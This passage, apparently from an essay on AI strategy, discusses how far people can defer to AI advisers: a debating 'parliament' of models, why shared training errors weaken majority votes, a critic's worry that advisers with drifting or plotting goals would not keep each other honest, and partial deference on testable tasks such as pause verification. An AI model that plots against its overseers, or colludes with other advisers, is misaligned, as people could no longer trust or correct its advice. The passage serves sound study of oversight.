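Asking several advisers could also help. Clymer suggests training a "parliament" of systems under slightly different conditions and letting them debate questions such as whether to release a model. If five advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. But shared errors would remove the gain, as with the ten safety tests, and systems are likely to share many errors if one company trains them on nearly the same data. The unanimous vote in Opper's poll could reflect a good argument or just similar training. Agreement among advisers from rival countries would be stronger evidence, although most leading models learn from much of the same text.

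In the discussion of *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, one critic doubted that a group of advisers would keep each other honest. The critic expected most of them to have vague goals that shift with their surroundings, rather than to be aligned or plotting, so the group might drift in any direction. Clymer replied that human institutions also contain people with mixed motives, yet tend to improve over time. The critic answered that most groups of people would probably fail if asked to solve alignment, so being as reliable as people isn't reassuring.

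The remaining option is to defer only on some tasks. Greenblatt expects this to matter well before anyone defers completely, and suggests that people could keep the strategic decisions if AI systems were trustworthy at everything else. A company might let AI systems design a way to verify a pause at data centres, because engineers from both countries could test it by trying to cheat. People would still decide when the pause should end, because nobody can test advice about that. Partial deference needs much less trust than full deference, but it works at human speed. It therefore suits a world that has already slowed down, and is less useful to the company with a three-month lead.
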